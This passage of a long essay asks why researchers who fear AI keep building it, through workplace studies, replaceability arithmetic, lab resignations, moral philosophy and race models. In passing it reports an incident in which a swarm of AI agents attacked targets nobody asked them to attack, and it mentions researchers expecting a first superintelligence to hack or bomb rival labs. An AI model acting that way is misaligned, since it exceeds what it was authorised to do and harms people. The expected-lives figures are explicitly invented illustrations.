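Some people in the field think the heads of the labs share this fatalism. David Krueger, an AI researcher who told Canada's parliament that he had been in the field for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI had existed, described their chief executives as desperate. In the record on openparliament.ca, he says they see themselves as a few years from building something that scares them and would like somebody to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible. Krueger thinks they are mistaken, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, and if nobody could get these, the race could not continue at anything like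 its present pace. He also listed other motives, including the belief that somebody else will do it, the desire to make a lot of money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

Krueger was describing other people's beliefs to argue against them, and he may have made them sound simpler than they are. An executive who says nobody can stop AI may mean that nobody will. The point about chips is a good answer to someone who thinks a halt is technically impossible, but it does little to answer someone who accepts that the world's governments could control the chips and expects them not to agree to do so. Yudkowsky takes the latter view. In notes he added to the TIME essay, he wrote that a coalition of nuclear powers could decide to stop AI, but that he did not expect it to happen.

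A researcher who thinks a halt is impossible can behave for years just like one who merely expects no halt, but different evidence should change their minds. The first should care whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, while the second should reconsider when two governments that distrust each other start to negotiate. Only the second has a reason to push for those talks in the meantime.

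Very little of the testimony so far comes from working researchers speaking about themselves. Yudkowsky spoke for researchers in general, Coxon for his former colleagues, and Krueger for chief executives. Hinton spoke for himself, but after he had quit, and Musk owns the company. The reports may still be true, because people have good reasons not to announce that they are helping to build something they think may kill everyone and that they feel unable to stop. But most of the evidence for a feeling of powerlessness consists of other people's impressions of it.

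### Workers who could not afford to object

Hardly anyone in these exchanges said that they needed their job too much to leave. That may be because frontier researchers are well paid, or because people whose visas depend on their employers are the least likely to post about it. The best evidence for this sense of powerlessness comes from ordinary technology workers.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They recruited through Twitter, programming forums, the Stack Overflow blog and a developers' meetup. Between May and August 2022 they received 115 responses, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of the respondents for about 40 minutes each. The engineers had a median of 15 years of coding experience. Military uses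 were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

Engineers' ability to get a concern addressed depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One interviewee reported a possible fault in a simulation of construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically and found a data entry error. Another worked for a payday lender and had come to object to payday lending. He said this was "not really a concern you can raise," because it would amount to asking the founders to shut down the company, and they would just let him leave.

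A pretraining researcher who thinks her lab should not build its next model is in much the same position as the man at the payday lender. Unlike him, she could ask to join a safety team, since frontier labs have them. Some of the engineers in the study got themselves reassigned, and one said that he had not stopped the project but had not contributed to it either.

Money and immigration status came up repeatedly. Respondents who had acted on their concerns mentioned savings, few debts or having nobody else to support, while others said they needed the job to provide for a family. One interviewee pointed out that Indians on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker in the United States to an employer, often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Another received life insurance money when a parent died, no longer needed the salary, and found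 it easier to act. One would expect that change if a lack of freedom had been the obstacle, although this is only one person's recollection.

Relationships with managers also made it harder for engineers to object. Some described hostile or authoritarian managers, but others found objecting harder because their boss was friendly. One said that working remotely had helped because he cared less about what his manager thought of him.

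Resigning had mixed results. One contractor complained that the company hired someone else, and felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the job badly. Two interviewees thought their departures had ended a project. One had been the only competent software developer on it, and the other heard that the client had cancelled after he left. These projects were small and already shaky, so they are a poor guide to what would happen at a company with hundreds of researchers. But they show that "someone else would have done it" is sometimes false, and that the person leaving may not find out until afterwards.

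Widder and colleagues say their results can't show how common this is, because people with ethical concerns chose to take part. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time, and he did not discuss any concerns about working there.

IT Brew (2026) describes a newer study with a larger sample, a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, and the researchers suggest that resisting such tasks could be "career-limiting". These results resemble a mild version of the puzzle about AI researchers, but they do not show how many developers object to such work and feel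 unable to refuse it. The feature was hypothetical, and some of those who said they would build it may approve of it.

### "Not mine to stop"

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) found something easy to confuse with powerlessness. They interviewed 21 people who worked on AI in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. They asked about their projects and the place of ethics in them. The systems ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons.

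These practitioners attributed responsibility to many parties, including themselves. Lawmakers, employers and clients decided what a system was for. The practitioners then made technical choices that nobody above them understood well enough to check. As one of them put it, there was always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Once the system was in use, its users and the system itself, which might keep learning, determined what it did. Orr and Davis call the practitioners "constrained autonomous agents", meaning experts who work within limits set by others but still bear some responsibility.

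Some of this deference had little basis. One participant praised his company as highly ethical and said its motto guided the business, but could not remember what the motto stood for. Another compared his firm to a gunmaker, which supplies the weapon but does not decide whom to shoot. Others worried about harm they could neither foresee nor control.

A person can think this way without feeling weak. She may know that she could sabotage or delay a project and still believe that the decision belongs to her manager, the client or parliament. Modern software makes this attitude easier to hold. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about responsibility for systems that developers assemble from existing modules, which many people work on before they become a product. An engineer who improves one module or tunes one part of a training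 run can truthfully say that she decided very little.

This matters because more power would not change what a researcher does if she thinks it is not her place to use it. She would have to come to believe that her employer has no right to make the decision either. Coxon argued roughly this when he wrote that private companies should not be the ones to launch the final stage of AI development.

These studies show that skilled, employable engineers can run into real limits when they object, and that those limits are tightest when they object to the whole business. None of the studies measures powerlessness among frontier researchers. Their participants mostly worked on things like drones, advertising, insurance software and chatbots, and nobody asked them about a technology that might kill everyone, including them. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reviewed what researchers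 know about AI developers' ability and willingness to use their power over the technology, and still described the developers' role as underexplored.

### A feeling, a judgement or an excuse

A researcher who says "I can't stop it" may be describing a feeling of powerlessness, making a judgement about what their actions would change, or giving an excuse they found afterwards. Only the feeling or the judgement could have kept them at work, because the excuse came after they had decided to continue.

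One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees believed that engineers had power but felt dreadful using it, which shows how much feeling and judgement can differ. He argued that software developers have a special duty to be difficult about ethics, because they can always find another job and "this work doesn't get done without us". He quit several jobs over his concerns. Yet he called raising a concern with a client one of the most terrifying moments of his life, and once felt so distraught about a task that he threw up in the parking lot before work. Another researcher might feel cheerful but be convinced by simple arithmetic that one resignation among a thousand staff changes nothing.

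Evidence could help distinguish a judgement that one cannot stop AI development from a feeling of powerlessness. Suppose someone showed half the researchers at a lab, chosen at random, how long earlier departures had delayed comparable projects. If the delays were longer than the researchers had supposed, those who stay because they judge that leaving would achieve little should raise their estimate of their own effect, and some should become more willing to leave or bargain. If they accept the new figure but their plans do not change at all, that judgement was not what kept them. A feeling of powerlessness might persist despite the same information. The feeling should show up instead in situations where objecting is easy and has worked before, for instance if researchers no longer bother to question a launch date in a meeting. Psychologists could ask separately about researchers' sense of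 control and the effects they expect from leaving, and see which better predicts who speaks up.

An excuse is harder to detect, because the person who makes it usually believes it. Another of the engineers came close to describing this from the inside when he said that, if money is tight or other people depend on you, you can "talk yourself into" thinking you have no real choice. His example is awkward because people with dependants often do have less choice, so the belief can be true as well as convenient.

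The best clue to whether a reason motivates researchers is when they started giving it. Hinton first cited technical sweetness and only later gave the replacement argument, so it is doubtful that the replacement argument had motivated him all along. Some researchers say that China will build superintelligence if they don't, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the competition has changed since 2015 and researchers may be responding to new facts.

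Better evidence would come from studies that begin before people have anything to excuse. Interviewers could ask recruits, when a lab offers them a job, how long its next model would be delayed if they turned the offer down, and then ask them every year how long it would be delayed if they left. Someone who has spent two years learning the quirks of one training system is usually harder to replace than she was on her first day, so an honest estimate should tend to rise. If hers falls while her manager's estimate of the same delay rises, she is probably rationalizing. Interviewers could also ask each researcher about a colleague. Someone who says that her own departure would change nothing, but that her colleague's would be a disaster for the project, does not really believe that individuals make no difference.

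## Would one researcher's leaving change anything?

Hanna, the invented engineer who tunes training algorithms in a team of sixty, thinks her resignation would delay the next model by a week at most. She may well be right, but her conclusion that leaving would be pointless follows only if a week doesn't matter. The replacement argument is about the size of her effect, and whether an effect of that size matters depends on how much a delay is worth.

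### When somebody else would do the job

The replacement argument is strongest at a lab with a fixed number of jobs and many applicants who are nearly as good as its staff. When Hanna leaves such a lab, it loses a few weeks to hiring and training her replacement. After that, its only loss is the difference in ability between the two of them.

Some labs may instead hire every good enough person they can find. At such a lab, anyone who joins after Hanna leaves would have joined anyway, so the lab loses all the work she would have done. A lab with more money than suitable candidates is close to this position, at least for rare skills such as keeping a training run going on thousands of chips. A researcher who says that anyone could replace her can check that claim against how long her team's last vacancy stayed open.

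The effect of Hanna's resignation also depends on where her replacement comes from. If he comes from a rival lab, that lab now has a vacancy, and the vacancy passes from employer to employer until somebody joins from outside the field. If he would otherwise have done safety work, her resignation leaves safety research with one person fewer, which is the opposite of what she wanted.

Even a lab that can't replace her loses less than its headcount suggests, because researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula, in which the speed of research progress is proportional to

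labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

It also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs. Losing 1 percent of the labour would then slow research by about 0.55 percent and overall AI progress by about 0.37 percent. The exponents are guesses, and the author finds a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. "Labour" here means the speed at which everyone works. A company gains more from doubling its staff's speed than from doubling their number, so losing one person should matter even less than the formula implies. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

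### As AI takes over the research

Leaving also achieves less if AI can do the leaver's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

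Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that share is too high. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But a lab whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and once Tadepalli counts this, AI's share falls below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

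Whichever share is right, AI now does much of the work engineers used to do by hand, so nobody would have to recruit a replacement for that part of Hanna's job. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". On other days, when everything breaks, the employee realises they have lost track of their own work.

The people who decide what the AI works on may be getting harder to replace. Anthropic argues that each researcher now steers far more work than before, so a good or bad choice of direction has larger consequences. But AI models are getting better at making these choices too. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice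 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the models may still have worse judgement overall.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. If a later model can, a lab will lose little labour when any one researcher leaves, and all researchers will be right to believe that their own work makes no difference. For now, AI probably makes most researchers easier to replace and a few harder to replace.

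### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 researchers do all the world's frontier capability work, and that at their present pace they will build a dangerous system in two years. One of them leaves, and her replacement starts the same day but is 10 percent less productive for the whole two years. The workforce loses a tenth of one researcher's output, or one part in 50,000 of the total. Two years is about 1,052,000 minutes, so if progress is proportional to labour, the dangerous system arrives about 21 minutes late.

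Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because safety researchers would use the time. Multiplying that reduction by the 8 billion people alive gives 80 million expected lives saved. Twenty-one minutes is one part in 25,000 of a year, so a delay that long would save about 3,200 expected lives.

The researcher who leaves reduces the risk of extinction by one chance in 2.5 million, a change too small for her or any study to detect. It can still matter, because it amounts to 3,200 expected lives, and few people would keep a job if they knew that quitting would save that many strangers. On the same assumptions, Hanna's week, which she thought too short to bother with, would be worth about 1.5 million expected lives.

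Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Delay | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement 10 percent less productive | 21 minutes | 3,200 |
| The same, with progress following Redwood Research's formula | 8 minutes | 1,200 |
| No replacement at all | 3.5 hours | 32,000 |
| Leaver does the work of 100 others, replacement 10 percent less productive than her | 35 hours | 320,000 |
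| Leaver does the work of 100 others, replacement is an ordinary researcher | 2 weeks | 3.2 million |
| Replacement 10 percent more productive | 21 minutes gained | 3,200 lost |

A researcher who contributes as much as a hundred others matters a great deal, but the effect of her leaving depends on who replaces her. Her departure sets the lab back 35 hours if it can find somebody almost as good, and two weeks if it can't.

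The figure for the value of a year's delay is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has measured anything like it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. If he is right, the estimate of one percentage point a year may be too low.

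### What would reverse the sign

The last row of the table is plausible. People who have come to dread their work may not be doing it very well, and an enthusiastic successor might do it better.

A researcher's departure does harm if the delay it causes is harmful. In the example, the whole frontier slows, but a real resignation slows only one lab. Someone who accepts the race argument will fear that this lets a less careful developer take the lead. Whether her leaving helps or harms therefore depends on which lab she leaves and where she goes next. If she leaves a careful lab for a careless rival, she may do harm both by slowing the first and by speeding up the second.

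Delay would also postpone whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths, and a 21-minute delay would mean 800. That still leaves 2,400 of the 3,200 lives. A year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point. These figures include only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about the generations who would never be born will consider extinction much worse.

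One researcher's labour has so little effect that almost anything else she does could outweigh it. If her presence gives the lab one extra chance in a million of catching a mistake that would kill everyone, staying saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so she should stay. But if a public resignation has one chance in 10,000 of bringing about rules that cut the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, it also saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so she should resign publicly. A researcher couldn't estimate either probability with any confidence, yet either could easily decide whether she should stay.

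### What followed when people left

No one could detect a 21-minute delay in a company's history. A policy change would be easier to see, and so might a long delay after someone exceptional left. But most of the well-known people who left worked on safety or policy, so their departures took little capability work away from the labs.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. The company had just merged its two main AI research groups to speed up their work, and it released Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, that December. Nothing suggests that his absence delayed Gemini. Hinton was 75 and was not running the project, so his departure is a poor test of what happens when a lab loses a key engineer. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has done so often since.

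OpenAI lost more in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led a team working on how to control AI far smarter than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Later that month it announced, in the same statement, a new safety committee and that it had begun training its next frontier model. Capability work continued, while the part of the company most concerned with the danger had lost its leaders. Sutskever may once have been worth a hundred ordinary researchers to OpenAI, but by most accounts he had done little there since the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so the company had had time to adjust to working without him.

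Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had more visible success. When he left that April, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox reported on these agreements, and within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from them and promised not to take back shares they had already earned. This is the clearest change of policy to follow any of these departures. Resigning would not have achieved it without speaking out and a journalist's reporting. The change did not slow the building of any model, but it let the next person leave and criticise the company with less risk of losing their shares.

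A large audience does not guarantee such a result. Leike's post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" reached 6 million views by paddo's count, and OpenAI did not rebuild his team. Kokotajlo objected to a particular contract that the company could drop without losing much, while Leike was asking it to change its priorities.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Neither departure is publicly known to have changed company policy. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff a month later, the median respondent estimated that the company's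 new model, Mythos Preview, had roughly quadrupled their output. Even a fraction of that gain would far outweigh the loss of one colleague's work.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the best test of the labour effect because he did pretraining, but it is not a good one, since he had been at Anthropic for four months at most. The work continued after he left. By September 23, about two weeks later, METR had judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. METR also found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but we can't tell from this whether his leaving slowed it slightly, because the comparison covers a much longer period than the few weeks after his departure.

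Coxon's words reached more people than anyone else's, more than 100 million overnight according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Four days after Coxon quit, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The resignation may not have caused this. Amodei himself cites the acceleration of AI progress since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since August 12, nearly four weeks before Coxon resigned. And paddo describes a coordinated launch for Amodei's essay that involved four chief executives, which would be hard to arrange in four days.

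Coxon's posts may have affected the timing or the wording, and they probably made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to break its promise. The company at least began to keep it. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access. A month earlier, paddo had written that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "changed nothing", which now looks too strong. Still, Anthropic had promised only to let outsiders watch the work, and it could keep that promise without stopping.

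Within days of Coxon's departure, the safety researchers Joe Benton, a team leader at Anthropic, and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also left. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both were joining METR to investigate cases in which AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions. Neither the labour effect nor a public warning fully describes their move, because they took their skills to a place where they might be more useful. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic that autumn. Adding one experienced researcher makes a large difference to a group that small, but a researcher who leaves a company for METR loses the power to fix what she finds there, and the company can redact her evidence.

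In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving Astra was a far bigger concession than any resignation has visibly won, and it depended on employees who had stayed to run the tests.

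None of these departures visibly slowed capability work, but given the arithmetic, we would expect that even if each had some effect. Speaking out has achieved more, with one clear success and perhaps a share in another. The list is also biased towards people who spoke publicly, because nobody writes articles about those who leave quietly. Someone who leaves quietly affects the work only through the loss of their labour.

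### Would having no effect excuse the work?

Suppose Hanna is right that her leaving would make no difference. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that would make it all right to stay.

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagined a hundred hungry bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's bowl of beans, so each has robbed somebody. They feel guilty, so when they return the next week, each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought it absurd that the new method should clear them. He held each bandit responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could perceive that fraction.

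This is a good answer to an engineer who says that her improvement to one part of one training run is too small to count. A frontier model consists of thousands of such improvements, and if none of them counts, nobody built it. But Glover's bandits have no replacements. The replacement argument is about cases where another bandit would take any bean that the first one left, and in those cases it is much less clear what the first one added to the villagers' hunger.

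Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case closer to the researcher's. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his account, the people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

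How well this works for AI again depends on how easily the labs could replace their staff. If they could not replace most of them, the smallest group is mostly lab employees, and Hanna clearly belongs to it. If another 5,000 equally good researchers are waiting for those jobs, all the present staff could resign without stopping anything. The group must then include people who have never worked at a lab, and it sounds strange to say that Hanna and a stranger who merely wants her job are harming anyone together. Still, a gunman can't excuse himself by pointing out that a second gunman stood ready in case he missed. Most people would reject that excuse at once, but they might be slower to reject Hanna's because, unlike the gunman, she doesn't mean to kill anyone.

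Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that the problem is less deep than it looks. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers who give up chicken change nothing, but one in 25 prevents an order for 25 birds, so on average each customer spares one. Kagan thought every case of this kind must contain triggers like the butcher's 25th sale, and that an act with a small chance of a large effect is as bad as its average effect.

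The 21-minute figure in the worked example needs an argument like this, because labs don't launch models to the minute. Suppose launches happen only on Tuesday mornings. Finishing the work 21 minutes later then usually doesn't change the launch date. But about one time in 480 the work misses the deadline and the launch is delayed by a week, so the average delay is still 21 minutes.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that some collective harms have no trigger. A long series of tiny steps can lead from comfort to agony, yet there may be no step at which the victim becomes worse off, because "worse off" is too vague to have a sharp boundary. This is a serious problem for Kagan's treatment of pain. It does little to help Hanna, because human extinction has about as sharp a boundary as anything can, and a safety measure is either in place when it is needed or not.

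Slack is a bigger worry. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has pointed out that real supply chains contain so much waste that one customer's chance of affecting an order may be far below the average. Labs have slack too, since a team that is 21 minutes behind before a launch can stay 21 minutes later. The true expected delay could therefore be much shorter than 21 minutes. It is unlikely to be zero, though, because tired people can't make up every delay, and catching up takes time away from the next model.

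Nefsky also argues, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference by itself, as long as the result might fail to happen for lack of such acts. On this view, Hanna's reasoning is wrong if a slowdown is possible but might fail because too few researchers refuse to work. Her refusal could then help bring it about, even though no single refusal is decisive. But if the queue of replacements is endless, no number of resignations could leave the labs short of people. Hers then couldn't help in this way, and she would need some other reason to leave.

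William MacAskill has defended the replacement argument more directly than any of these philosophers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he argued that someone who takes a lucrative job in a harmful industry may do little extra harm, since another person would have done the job anyway, while the money she gives to charity would not otherwise have gone there. He is right to compare her with her replacement, but his argument justifies only people who do something good with the position, not a researcher who keeps the salary. The extra harm can also be large. If a good charity can save a life for about $5,000, making up for the 3,200 expected lives in the worked example would take $16 million in donations. MacAskill later became more cautious. In 2017 he and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater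 good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases.

All of these arguments start from the consequences of a person's work. Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), thought that something else mattered as well. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague offers George a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will push the research along faster. Judged by consequences alone, accepting is obviously right, because George's family would have an income and the weapons would take longer to arrive.

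Williams thought this answer ignored George's commitments and his special responsibility for what he does himself, as distinct from what other people do if he refuses. Opposing these weapons is part of who George is, and it isn't reasonable to expect him to give that up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. Williams therefore gives a researcher a reason to leave even if the replacement argument is entirely correct, because by leaving she avoids building the system herself.

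Williams does not show that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion case, captors will kill twenty people unless a traveller shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen go free. Williams thought the traveller should probably shoot. A safety researcher with good evidence that her presence made extinction less likely would be closer to the traveller than to George, and if she left to avoid taking part, other people would bear the risk. George also thinks the weapons should not exist, whereas many frightened AI researchers want the technology to exist, only later or more safely, and have wanted it since they were students. If an engineer dreads the next model but also badly wants to see it work, she would go against one of her own commitments whether she left or stayed, and Williams's argument doesn't settle which she should choose.

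## Do some stay because they expect to make the outcome better?

Many researchers who fear AI and still build it don't feel useless. In *The Singularity Paradox*, a blog post prompted by Coxon's resignation, Alberto describes two groups inside every AI company. One group would rather do anything else but believes AI will kill us without them. The other is doing the work it most wants to do and believes AI will save us because of them. Both groups go to work because they expect to make a difference, which is nearly the opposite of Hanna's reason for staying. Alberto gives no numbers, though, and plenty of engineers probably belong to neither group.

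### The race argument

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 15 percent if a careful lab leads the field, 20 percent if its rival leads, and 5 percent if every developer stops until safety research has caught up. The careful lab cannot make every developer stop, and if it drops out, the rival leads. It can therefore choose only between 15 and 20 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that difference amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

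A researcher at the careful lab who accepts these numbers would prefer the general stop to any other outcome. She can vote for it, sign letters asking for it and keep working at the lab without contradicting herself. She also feels powerless in one respect, since she thinks her lab can affect who builds the technology but not whether anyone does.

Anthropic reasons in much this way. According to Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, the company warned in 2026 that if one lab paused alone, and nobody could verify the pause, the least cautious developers might take the lead. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei predicted that the commercial race would keep heating up and wrote that "the only solution is legislation". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applies the same argument to countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that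 America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei uses the argument to support a rule that binds everyone, while Bessent uses it to oppose slowing down. It supports only Amodei's conclusion, because it justifies continuing while no general stop is on offer but doesn't justify refusing one.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e*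 is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays whenever *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words whenever *s* is larger than Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford without losing the race is therefore

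*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1, if Δ/*e* is more than 1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 and a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses safety of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4 the risk falls to 50 percent, and at 0.2 it disappears.

A lab that enters a race to make it safer may make it more dangerous, because a leader with a close rival has less time to spare for safety. If the teams' capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Between bitter rivals, that smaller gap raises the average risk from 67 to 83 percent. The race argument usually treats the rival's 20 percent risk as fixed, but the careful lab's entry may have raised it. If the rival would have run only a 12 percent risk without a close competitor, the careful lab made things worse by entering, and leaving may not undo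 that.

No team in the 2016 model can decide to stop, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that option in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines two countries, each of which puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, a country has a strong case for rushing too. If the other isn't, rushing adds 40 points of risk, and only a country that wanted very badly to win would think that worthwhile.

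Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. It is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, people who keep saying that the other side will never stop can help make that true. Carlsmith admits that real races may be worse than either game, because a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless.

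We can use the same invented numbers to work out when the careful lab should drop out. If its exit would bring about a general stop with probability *p*, the risk after an exit is 20 − 15*p* percent. When *p* is one third, this equals 15 percent, the risk if the careful lab leads. If staying gives the lab only an even chance of leading, the risk of staying is 17.5 percent, and *p* needs to be only one sixth for an exit to match it. Few people at Anthropic seem to think an exit has even that much chance of bringing about a general stop, and they may be right. But these sums assume that the lab doesn't make a general stop less likely by staying in the race, and a company that tells governments a race is under way could easily have that effect.

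The five-point gap between the labs is also suspect. If the staff of each lab think their own is the careful one, both will race without guilt, and at least one group will be wrong. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, which he has also left. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article of October 5, 2026. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, Wu said that OpenAI dwelt on the benefits and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic dwelt on the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were evil.

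The chance to improve the outcome matters most to people who expect a single winner. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, writes that many researchers believe the first true superintelligence will immediately stop all other AI research, whether by hacking the other labs, persuading them or bombing their data centres. Anyone who believes this and thinks they can build a well-behaved superintelligence has reason to work around the clock.

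Even so, an engineer at the careful lab both improves its chance of leading and speeds up the whole race. Suppose her work raises that chance by one in 10,000. With a five-point gap, this saves 40,000 expected lives. But in the earlier example, a researcher whom nobody could replace also brought the dangerous system three and a half hours closer, for an expected loss of 32,000 lives. The two effects almost cancel, and slightly different guesses would reverse the result. The race argument justifies her capability work only if improving her lab's chance of leading saves more expected lives than speeding up the race loses.

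### Influence from inside

One version of the race argument depends less on winning. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes Amodei's long-standing hope that a safety-conscious lab at the frontier will set standards that other labs feel obliged to copy. A similar hope can keep a researcher at a lab, since she may be able to improve what her employer does even though she can't stop it.

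Carlsmith described this reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, he was leaving to help Anthropic decide what character its model Claude should have. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought that Anthropic might well play an important part in that, and that nobody had an adequate plan for preventing it. After a year working on it, the best plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem.

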